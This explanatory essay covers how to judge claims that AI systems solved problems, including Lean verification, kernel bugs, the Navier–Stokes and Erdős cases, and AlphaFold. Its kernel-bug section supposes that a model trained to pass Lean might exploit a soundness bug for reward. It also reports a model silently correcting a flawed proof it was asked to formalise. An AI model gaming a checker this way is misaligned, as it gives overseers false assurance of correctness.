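# How to judge claims that AI systems have solved a problem: demonstrated and extrapolated capability

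## What is claimed when an AI system is said to have solved a problem

When a company or research group announces that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has solved a problem, the announcement usually combines a result that other people can check, such as a proof or a working program, with a wider claim about what the system can do or what its successors will do. The wider claim may be wrong even if the result is sound, and a sceptic who finds the wider claim overblown may dismiss a sound result along with it. Judging such an announcement mostly means assessing the evidence for each part separately.

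Most of the AI systems in these claims are large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text (and often code and images) and produce their answers piece by piece. Many now work as agents, with extra code around the model that lets it run programs, search the web, look at the results and try again. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness, and counts the model and harness together as the agent. So "the AI" in a headline may mean a model alone, a model with a harness, or a model with a harness and a mathematician steering it.

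A picture of these systems formed in 2024, or even 2025, is out of date. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, and in August OpenAI published new results on ten more problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, lists all of these. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) estimated that agents could reliably complete some software tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. By December the strongest systems often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

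Bengio and colleagues also call these abilities "jagged" because leading systems did some very hard things well but failed at simpler ones, such as counting the objects in a picture. One ability is a fair guide to another in people. A number theorist, for example, can nearly always count the chairs in a photograph. It is a much weaker guide in AI systems, which is a large part of why announcements about them are hard to interpret.

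### Performance, capability and effect

Performance is what a system did on some occasion. Capability is what it could do under suitable conditions. Effect is what changes in the world because people use it. People can observe performance and effect, but they can only infer capability.

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) proposes that a model has a capability just when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The scare quotes are in the original, and the definition does not require a model to have intentions. Under this definition, a capability can stay the same while performance varies with the wording of the question or the available tools. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for getting a system's best performance through prompts, tools, computing time and human help.

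Demonstrated capability is what observers have seen a system do on stated tasks under stated conditions. Extrapolated capability is what they infer from that about other tasks, other conditions or later systems. Extrapolation is reasonable, since decisions to buy or regulate a tool depend on what it will do in future as well as what it has done. But it needs evidence that the original observation does not contain.

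A system's effect is even further removed from what it has been shown to do. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do with it. For example, inexperienced programmers might manage to write malicious software with a model's help even if the model could not do so alone. Capable systems also go unused when checking their output takes more effort than doing the work without them. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao assumes that research-level tools will arrive and asks what the goals of mathematical research are, a question about effect that no machine proof would answer.

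### The inferences, in order

A full-blown announcement asks its reader to accept up to ten things.

1. An output exists. The evidence is the output itself, made public, with the name of the system and the date.
2. The output is correct. Somebody other than its producer has to check it. In mathematics the strongest check is a formal proof, written in a language that lets a program verify every step; in medicine it is an experiment.
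3. It answers the problem named. Specialists compare what the system solved with the problem as their field understands it.
4. It is new. This takes a search of the literature by people who know where to look. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped to move about 100 of the open questions collected under the name of the mathematician Paul Erdős into the "solved" column, and that most of this help was a kind of literature search.
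5. The AI did the work. Here the evidence is the prompts, the logs and an honest account of what people contributed.
6. The system succeeds at a known rate. Readers need the whole attempted set, meaning every problem that the system received, failures included. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions without it "a numerator without a denominator".
7. The result covers a class of problems. The evidence is success on fresh problems from a stated class, which someone else chose. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes getting the same numbers when one repeats an experiment from reaching the same conclusion when one varies the set-up. A claim about a class needs the varied set-up.
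8. It holds in ordinary use. Only observation of the actual work will do, with its messy requests, its usual users and its usual checks.
9. It will hold for later systems. This needs comparable measurements over time, and some reason to think that whatever drove the improvement will continue.
10. It will transform an economy or a science. Ability is only one ingredient; the evidence must also cover cost, adoption and whatever else limits output. People define "transformative" in different ways, so the claim needs a definition as well.

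The order follows a typical announcement and is not strictly logical. For example, a proof that a system finds in a forgotten journal is not new, but it can still save a mathematician a year of work.

Good evidence for each step of an inference may not add up to good evidence for its conclusion. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives a constructed example from law. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the relevant texts are supplied. Lawyers who review drafts from a research tool catch 99% of the invented citations. Both figures can be true while one finished memo in five has a serious defect, because the tool overlooks a controlling precedent on 20% of requests. The test did not measure whether the model could find precedents, and the lawyers checked only for invented citations, so multiplying 0.90 by 0.99 does not give the share of memos without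 serious defects.

Combining the results of two studies can mislead even when both concern the same systems and the same drafts. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of defects on average, but the systems with the best test scores fail mostly by leaving things out, which reviewers miss, while weaker systems invent citations, which any reviewer catches. The average then overstates the share of defects that reviewers catch from the best-scoring systems, which are the ones a firm is most likely to buy.

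Sellers of legal research tools advertised them as free of "hallucinations" (false or invented statements) because the tools drew on trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues, whose evaluation Reynolds cites, then found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries to the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools. The vendors had inferred what the tools would assert from how they worked, without checking their output. A firm that wants to use such a tool can test it more directly by sampling its own finished memos and counting the defects. A low defect count would support using the tool for this work, but would leave open whether the model has any general talent for law.

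### What one success shows, and one failure

Suppose a system has a 1% chance of solving any given problem of a certain kind. If it attempts 200 such problems and the outcomes are independent, the chance that it solves at least one is 1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 87%. An announcement that it had solved one would then be true, but would not show that the system is reliable, because it would still have a 99% chance of failing on the next problem.

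An AI system can solve an open problem even if most AI attempts at similar problems fail. Early in 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported a proof that Tao called "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem. The same article described a new database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, which showed success rates of one to two per cent. Those rates belong to the models of that time, but a system at any level of ability can solve a problem and still have a low success rate.

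One success shows that a task is possible, and sometimes that is enough. A theorem stays proved no matter how many earlier attempts failed. Harding and Sharadin remark that for some harmful abilities, a single instance may be cause for concern.

Even a correct answer can fail to show that a system has the capability being tested. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly, but this is no evidence that it can add. Harding and Sharadin imagine an expert, Kevin, who separates Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake. He may have seen these same vases before, with their labels, or he may be sorting them by condition in a set where the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. Such explanations are much less plausible for a long, correct proof of a statement that nobody had proved, so one such proof is far stronger evidence of capability than one right answer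 in a quiz, although it still doesn't show how often the system would succeed.

Failure is harder to interpret. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, complain that researchers are quick to say that a language model can perform well without real competence, but much slower to say that it can perform badly despite having that competence. In one of their examples, Lakretz and colleagues had found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the task itself. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than those in the human test.

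Computing time can also determine whether a model solves a problem. Geiping and colleagues built a model that refines its internal state in repeated passes before it answers. They gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". The model favoured "jars" after a few passes, but the same model favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

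Failure is stronger evidence that a capability is missing when it persists after experimenters have removed the other likely explanations. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) draws this point from research on infants and animals. Babies drop toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so their poor motor control was hiding what they knew. By contrast, chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, but when researchers taught the chimpanzee Nim sign language instead, he still never acquired its syntax. For an AI system, the other explanations include a poor prompt, missing tools and a small budget, and the list is open-ended. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) accordingly describes making sure that a capability is absent as particularly challenging.

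This reasoning can be abused. If an enthusiast may blame every failure on the prompt, nobody can refute the claim that "the system can do it". Specifying the claim avoids this problem. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between a capability being completely absent, partially present and robustly present. One genuine success is enough to refute complete absence, while one failure refutes, at most, perfect reliability. Between these extremes, only a success rate is informative, and only when it is reported with the conditions under which it was measured.

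Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 open Erdős problems, which Bloom had picked for interest and difficulty. The systems had $300 and up to 72 hours for each problem, with no human help, and received credit only for a formal proof. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, scored 3% and the others scored zero. This is a demonstrated rate under those conditions, and a larger budget or a newer model might achieve a higher one. A system that found a correct argument but could not formalise it would have received no credit for that problem.

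### An invented announcement

Here is an announcement from an imaginary company about an imaginary system, Tern-2, and an imaginary conjecture in graph theory, the mathematics of networks.

| Sentence | Status | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| "Tern-2 has produced a proof of the Ostrava conjecture, open since 1987, and a proof checker has accepted it." | Demonstrated, once the file is public | Confirmation that the formal statement matches the conjecture, and that no earlier proof exists |
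| "The system found the argument by itself." | Inferred | Prompts and logs, including those of abandoned runs |
| "Tern-2 can now do research-level graph theory." | Inferred | A success rate on problems that outsiders chose |
| "Mathematicians can hand it their open questions and get on with other work." | Inferred | A study of mathematicians who did so, with the time they spent on checking |
| "Within two years its successors will settle most open problems in the field." | Predicted | A measured trend, and a reason to expect it to continue |

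All but the last sentence are phrased as plain fact, and the words "can now" extend the claim from one theorem to a whole discipline. The company could have limited its third sentence to what was demonstrated by writing "We gave Tern-2 forty open problems in graph theory, and it settled three." That version is less exciting, but a mathematician deciding whether to pay for the system would learn far more from it.

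### The price of each mistake

In Matteo Wong's *The Edge of Mathematics*, Tao says that a big crowd of people badly want AI success stories and an "equal and opposite crowd" want to dismiss all AI progress. Some of this disagreement is about words. Nguyen traces several famous disagreements over whether AI systems are intelligent to one party looking at performance and another at reasoning or efficiency. But people also act on these beliefs, and they are worse off if they credit AI with too much or too little.

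Believing too much is the more familiar mistake, but dismissing a true claim can also cause harm. A lawyer who trusts an advertisement for an AI tool may file a brief containing a false statement. A government that dismisses a real advance in finding software flaws has less time to repair its own systems. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early may entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

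Dismissals of AI systems also go out of date. In September 2024 Tao compared working with an OpenAI model to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". By March 2026 he was calling current models "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics, according to *Terence Tao* (Nicholson, 2026), an article on OpenAI's website. OpenAI has an interest in that story, but Bloom, who has no such stake, holds a similar view. He runs the website that collects the Erdős problems and has criticised their use as a measure of AI progress, because many of those that AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods. Yet in a paper with Adamczewski, he describes the solutions to three famous Erdős problems, including the unit distance conjecture, as "a watershed moment" in AI's ability to do meaningful mathematical research.

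## Checking that the answer is correct

An AI's answer has to be right before it matters whether it is new or how much help the system had. People usually check answers with a formal proof, expert review, software tests or a laboratory experiment, and passing each kind of check means something different.

| Check | What a pass guarantees | What it can miss | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms, barring a bug in the checker | A formal statement that differs from the intended theorem; errors in the written version | Hours of AI work for a short paper, far more for a long one, plus an expert's time to read the statement |
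| Expert reading | Competent people followed the argument and found no error | Errors that careful readers overlook | Days to years of specialists' time |
| Software tests | The program gave the expected results on the inputs that someone tried | All other inputs, and mistakes in the tests | Usually little to run, more to write |
| Laboratory experiment | The predicted effect appeared under the conditions of the experiment | Chance results, faulty equipment, other conditions | Often weeks to years, plus materials |

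Tests and experiments cover only some of the cases that matter. A sorting program might pass fifty tests and still crash on an empty list because none of the tests used one. Sometimes the tests themselves are wrong. Experimental results can also be due to chance. Suppose an AI system proposes 100 drug compounds, none of which works, and a laboratory calls a compound effective if chance alone would produce such a good result at most 5% of the time. About five will pass. If the laboratory repeats the experiment on those five, most likely none will pass again. Even a compound that does kill bacteria in a dish may not help a patient.

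A proof covers every case, which is why the best-checked claims about AI come from mathematics. Formal proofs, which are written as code, used to be rare because they took so much work. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), recalls that the big formalisation projects needed teams of volunteers. He also mentions the "de Bruijn factor", the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. One of his readers reported factors of around 1,000 for some basic results about Turing machines, a simple mathematical model of a computer. AI now writes most of this code. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model can use to verify their own papers.

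### What a Lean check involves

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura first developed at Microsoft in 2013, is the most popular language for formal proofs among mathematicians. A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. The author, whether a person or an AI, writes out the steps of a proof or calls small programs that search for them. A core program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules. Readers can therefore accept a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it, though they still have to trust the kernel and know what the statement means.

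In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena Project blog, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, shows how a formal statement can go wrong. His example is a short piece of Lean code equivalent to the statement that, for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> ≠ c<sup>n</sup>. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but the theorem is about positive whole numbers, and Lean's natural numbers include zero. Since 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>, the statement is false. The code still compiles, meaning that Lean processes it without an error, but this shows only that the statement is well formed. Lean would reject any proof of it but accept a disproof, which a careless company could then announce as a verified counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

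The name of a Lean statement does not establish what the statement means. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that anyone can write something complicated and call it `TheRiemannHypothesis`. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains statements of several famous theorems and conjectures that its maintainers have checked. For any other statement, a Lean expert has to read it and every definition it relies on that Mathlib does not supply.

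Checking a proof written in Lean, a formal proof language, can be very quick. A mathematician quoted on skybrian-links received a 12-page PDF with an AI-generated counterexample involving Hopf algebras, a type of algebraic structure. He replied that he did not read AI-generated informal mathematics and asked for all of it in Lean. Four hours later he had a 1,076-line file written by the model Fable. In under five minutes he confirmed that the statement used only concepts from Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, that it did assert a counterexample, and that the proof compiled.

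Checking a formal statement can also be very slow. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. For the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formalised in October 2026, about 5,600 lines contain the crucial definitions, and in mid-November he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The theorem says that every finite simple group appears on a certain list. If Axiom's code had wrongly defined a group on the list, the real group would probably be missing, the statement would be false, and no proof could exist. But the proof does not rule out a definition that let extra groups onto the list, because that would make the theorem weaker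 but still true.

After checking the statement, a reviewer checks that the code compiles. Lean changes every month, so a file shared on its own may compile on one computer and fail on another. The Lean community therefore asks for a complete project that records which versions of Lean and its libraries the code needs. Large proofs can also be hard to compile. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked Buzzard to look at the 13 million lines of code. He isolated them from the rest of his computer, since Lean code can delete files, and soon ran out of memory. He told the company that he could not make any claims about the work until he saw it compile. Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled on it.

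A Lean project can build without errors even if Lean never checked the proof. The project normally has a main file that lists the other files to compile, and if the file with the main theorem is not on that list, Lean does not compile it.

Next, someone has to check what the proof assumes. Lean's standard axioms are the axiom of choice, a rule that two statements which imply each other are equal, and a rule for treating equivalent objects as the same. A user can add other axioms, including false ones, or write `sorry` in place of a missing step. The command `#print axioms`, followed by the name of a theorem, lists the axioms its proof depends on. If the list includes `sorryAx`, there is a gap somewhere. If it includes an added axiom, the proof may have assumed what it was meant to show.

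Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for checking code from untrusted sources. Someone other than the prover writes the target statement in a "challenge file", and comparator checks that the submitted code proves that statement using only the permitted axioms. In a discussion of how to deal with dubious claims, Rute (2025) argued that challenge files should import nothing outside Mathlib, so that everybody has a clear target. This restriction works well for the Hopf algebra counterexample but much less well for the classification of finite simple groups, because most of what that target statement relies on is not in Mathlib.

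### Bugs in the kernel

All of this relies on the kernel to reject bad steps, and in July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two bugs that could make it accept a proof of any statement. Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit that bug only by running malicious code in the same process as the kernel. Such code already offered more direct ways to get a false proof accepted, and the bug did not affect comparator.

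The other bug was more serious. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The code contained no `sorry`, but the proof worked only because the kernel mishandled certain nested definitions. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", from which every other statement follows, according to the developers' account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report.

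According to *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), Comparator would not have caught this trick. An outside checker called nanoda did not have the same bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

Bugs like these are a bigger worry with AI proofs than with human ones. A mathematician trying to prove something about fluids is unlikely to stumble on a malformed nested definition that the kernel wrongly accepts. A system trained to get proofs past Lean might find one, because the trick earns the same reward as a real proof. Fortnow's readers disagreed about how likely this is. One thought a wrongly coded statement was a more likely source of error, while another thought "an unchecked AI swarm" might abuse a bug.

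After developers fix a bug in a kernel, anyone can recheck old proofs with the corrected version and with kernels that other people wrote independently. A false proof would go undetected only if all of these kernels accepted it. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, Lean 4.36.0 includes a command that checks proofs with its own kernel and four independent ones.

Artificial Wasteland is a website written by AI models, and in November 2026 the models audited the 26 Lean files behind its claims. After small repairs to two files that no longer compiled under the latest version of Lean, every kernel accepted all 26. But thirteen English statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

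### OpenAI's October release

Some of the papers that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026 also claim more than their Lean code proves. An internal model produced the 722 manuscripts, which report progress on 372 problems, and around 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. According to Buzzard's post, 290 theorems have code, but in about 38 of those (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. He stresses that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. His impression is that the company decided to publish while some formalisations were incomplete.

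One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality. The conjecture concerns local rings, algebraic objects that describe a shape near a single point, and a number called the multiplicity, which measures how badly behaved the shape is there. Lech conjectured that a certain kind of extension of the ring, called flat, never lowers this number. The headline theorem in the Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls this already impressive, but it does not mean that a machine has checked Lech's conjecture. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) wrote that they believe the code for the paper on the "homotopy hypothesis", from another part of mathematics, has the same shortcoming.

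As of mid-November, nobody had systematically put the whole release through the checks Buzzard recommends, though he had no reason to think any of them would fail.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after it posted them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. Lean rejects a step with the wrong sign because it does not follow from the one before, but none of the three had Lean code. Others among the roughly 400 papers without code may also contain serious mistakes, since these were only the ones that somebody found within a day. A paper with Lean code can still contain a sign error if Lean checked only part of it. In the paper on Lech's conjecture, for example, Lean checked a corollary but not the theorem,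 so an error could lie between the two.

The same distinction came up in December, when OpenAI posted six papers about the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure, the structure that makes calculus possible on it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof establishes one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also claim that infinitely many such "exotic" spheres exist, but readers have to rely on the written arguments for that.

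### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Even when Lean has checked a proof of the main theorem, the written proof may be a different one. People argued over this after OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The question was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, even though viscosity tends to smooth out its motion. The agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the effort began. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to formalise it. OpenAI published the written paper and the Lean code together.

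Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the written proof with the Lean proof in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* and found that the two contain different arguments. They take no position on whether the written proof is correct, but they argue that the Lean check gives no assurance that it is.

A model asked to formalise a flawed proof may correct it instead, as an example from school algebra shows. The polynomial p(x) = x<sup>3</sup> − x<sup>2</sup> − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, because it equals (x − 1)<sup>2</sup>(x + 1). GPT-6 Astra was given a bad proof of this, which factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)<sup>2</sup>, and asked to write that argument in Lean. The factorisation is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. The model returned a correct Lean proof that used the correct factors. It would therefore be wrong to report that Lean had verified the original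 proof, even though the theorem is true and the code is sound.

When an AI system formalises a written proof, its code may depart from the written argument because nothing checks that the two match. The model receives a formal statement and the written proof, and revises its code until Lean accepts it. If the written argument is wrong, the model has to depart from it to produce code that Lean accepts.

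One mismatch between the written and Lean versions of the Navier–Stokes paper is in a lemma about undoing a derivative. The lemma bounds the result and its derivatives up to order m in terms of the original function and its derivatives. The written version needs derivatives of the original up to order m + 4, while the Lean version needs them up to order m + 5. Both proofs split the function into waves, each with a frequency k, which is a point on a two-dimensional grid. Undoing the derivative can magnify a wave by up to a constant times 1 + |k|. If the derivatives up to order m + 4 are bounded, each wave still contributes at most a constant times (1 + |k|)<sup>−3</sup>, and these contributions have a finite sum over the grid. The Lean proof uses one more derivative, which changes the exponent to −4.

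The paper states a stronger bound than the one Lean checked. The stronger bound does not look wrong, because such a sum over a two-dimensional grid is finite for any exponent below −2. The Lean proof reached the final theorem with the weaker bound, so the theorem does not depend on the stronger one.

The other mismatch is more substantial and concerns a bound on a term involving the pressure, which the paper uses to show that two solutions of the equations are the same. The written proof relies on a published theorem about Riesz transforms, which are standard operations in this field. The Lean proof uses a more elementary fact instead. Its bound also involves the gradient of the difference between the two solutions, and the two bounds are not directly interchangeable.

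A formal proof of the right statement establishes the theorem, whatever the accompanying paper contains. Bastounis and colleagues accept this when they write that the Lean code "merely tells us that the theorem is correct". The word "merely" is out of place for anyone who wants to know whether AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, because they are asking whether the theorem is true. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement is equivalent to what mathematicians set out to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) says of formal proofs in general. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's official description of the problem, told the magazine that he was thrilled that it was solved.

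Getting the statement right mattered in this case. In January 2026, Vergo and Skrivan (2026) discussed someone else's claim to have settled the problem. The claim used a formal statement from an online collection, which Skrivan remembered as mostly AI-generated. Skrivan thought the statement was wrong.

OpenAI's announcement came out before the criticism and does not address it. The company described its code as "formalizations of the results presented in" its papers. That wording covers the results but not the arguments used to prove them, though a reader could fairly assume that the results include the lemmas. A mathematician who wants to use the bound with m + 4 derivatives in another problem has only the written proof to rely on, and should either read it closely or use the weaker bound from the code.

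Bastounis and colleagues also argue, much more generally, that no program can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. They imagine a textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers, and then does some easy algebra with 1/(n + 1). If there is no such n, the passage is meaningless and a faithful translator should refuse to translate it. But no algorithm can always tell whether n exists, even with a device that solves the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will eventually stop). A Lean translation of the meaningless passage can still compile, because Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty.

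This result concerns all possible texts and has little bearing on any one theorem. An expert can check a particular formal statement, just as programmers can often show that a particular program stops even though no method works for every program. The argument has more force against translating whole libraries when nobody reads each statement. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, and its researchers claimed to have translated 56% of the target statements in one of them. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, looked at that textbook and could not find one translated statement without a fatal error. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful mainly by using other AI systems. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI's role, but they warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that a rushed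 effort to formalise everything would probably do "lasting damage".

### What expert readers add

Before formal proofs became easy to produce, mathematicians relied on reading each other's work, and even the best of them could be left unsure. Peter Scholze, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had "some small lingering doubts" about a proof of his own. A team led by Johan Commelin verified it in Lean with only minor corrections. According to slides from Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof "without fully understanding" it. The check is reassuring about the theorem, but a Lean check can succeed even if nobody involved could explain why the theorem is true.

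Expert reading was central in the case of the unit distance conjecture, where outside mathematicians checked the AI's disproof and wrote a companion paper. Paul Erdős had conjectured that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n, and more slowly than n<sup>1+δ</sup> for every fixed δ above zero. A single arrangement with surprisingly many unit distances would not refute this. A disproof has to describe arrangements of more and more points in which the number of such pairs keeps exceeding n<sup>1+δ</sup> for some fixed δ above zero. A reviewer therefore has to confirm that the arrangements exist, that the distances equal one, and that the count is right as n grows.

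Readers who work through an argument in this way can also find out which idea made it succeed and whether the idea applies elsewhere. They can't learn either from Lean's acceptance of a proof. But the reading takes time, and AI-generated proofs can be unpleasant to read. In September 2026, hours before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released three papers on closely related problems, which he had worked on with Levent Alpöge and several AI models. He called the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge had sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", and he apologised for one of the three papers as "AI slop". All three results nevertheless had Lean-verified proofs. Buckmaster held back a fourth result because its verification had not finished. Fortnow sees a new use for Lean in this, as a time-stamp that lets mathematicians claim a theorem before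 they have written it up in a form others can follow.

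## Checking that the problem is the one named, that the solution is new, and what the AI contributed

The claim that an AI system solved a problem can be false even if the proof is correct. The proof may settle a narrower or different problem, it may repeat a known result, or people may have supplied the decisive idea. Lean cannot detect any of this because it checks only whether the proof derives the theorem from the axioms.

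### Narrower problems

In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team announced that its best agent had "autonomously resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems", as quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). The nine were formal statements, and some problems have several parts, so Adamczewski and Bloom count only seven problems behind them. "Nine problems" would therefore be wrong even if all nine proofs were correct. The agent clearly settled four of the seven. In a fifth, #741, the answer depends on what Erdős meant by "density", a measure of how large a share of the whole numbers a set takes up. The agent disproved the claim for one meaning and proved it for another, and a third is still open. It settled two of the three parts of #12, and only a variant of #138.

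A result can also match its headline exactly but leave out the case that specialists care about more. According to the Jacobian conjecture, every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has an inverse that is also a polynomial map. The counterexample of July 2026 is in three dimensions, and adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged extends it to any higher dimension, so the general conjecture is false. The counterexample has no bearing on the two-dimensional case, which, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), is the one experts mostly care about and remains wide open.

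*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems in its October release and solutions to special cases of another 27%. It is fair to say that AI made progress on 372 problems, but not that it solved all of them.

### AlphaFold and protein folding

The best-known argument over which problem an AI had solved comes from biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. For decades biologists used "the protein-folding problem" as a name for several questions, including how to predict the final shape from the order of the amino acids and how the chain reaches that shape. Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in the 1960s that a chain can't find its shape by trying every possibility. If each of 100 amino acids could take three positions,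 there would be 3<sup>100</sup>, or about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>, shapes to try, yet many proteins fold in less than a second.

In November 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 achieved a median score of about 92 out of 100 in CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The organisers treat a score of around 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. DeepMind announced "a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology", and much of the press reported that AI had solved protein folding.

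DeepMind could reasonably defend its claim to have solved the protein-folding problem. Its announcement defined the problem as working out what shape a protein folds into, and many biologists used the phrase that way. The test, CASP, was blind, and its co-founder John Moult agreed that the problem was in some sense solved.

Critics replied that predicting a protein's shape does not explain how it folds. AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 known structures and from comparisons between related proteins in different species. It outputs a shape but does not show how the chain reaches it, how long that takes or why it sometimes goes wrong. These questions were part of the original problem and are still being researched.

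In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for "protein structure prediction", which accurately describes what AlphaFold does. Some work remains even on that problem, because some proteins switch between shapes and others have no fixed shape. A drug designer who needs the shape of an ordinary, stable protein could reasonably call the problem solved, but someone studying a disease in which proteins misfold could not.

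### What "open" meant in October 2025

The Erdős problems caused the most public embarrassment over novelty. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing erdosproblems.com and thought problem #339 looked too easy to be open. He gave it to ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. Sawhney then teamed up with Mark Sellke of OpenAI, and they used the model to find existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11 (Howlett, 2026, *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*).

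The first public claims were accurate. According to eWeek's *Math-etic! GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted on October 12 that GPT-5 Pro had "solved" #339, with the quotation marks his own, by finding that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. Sellke then posted about ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, later wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". By changing "listed as open" to "previously unsolved", Weil's post presented the results of a literature search as ten discoveries.

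Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". When he marks a problem as open, he means he has not seen a paper that solves it. GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know about. Weil deleted his post. The Decoder reported that the researchers admitted their mistake, and criticised Bubeck, who knew what the model had done, for using the ambiguous phrase "found solutions".

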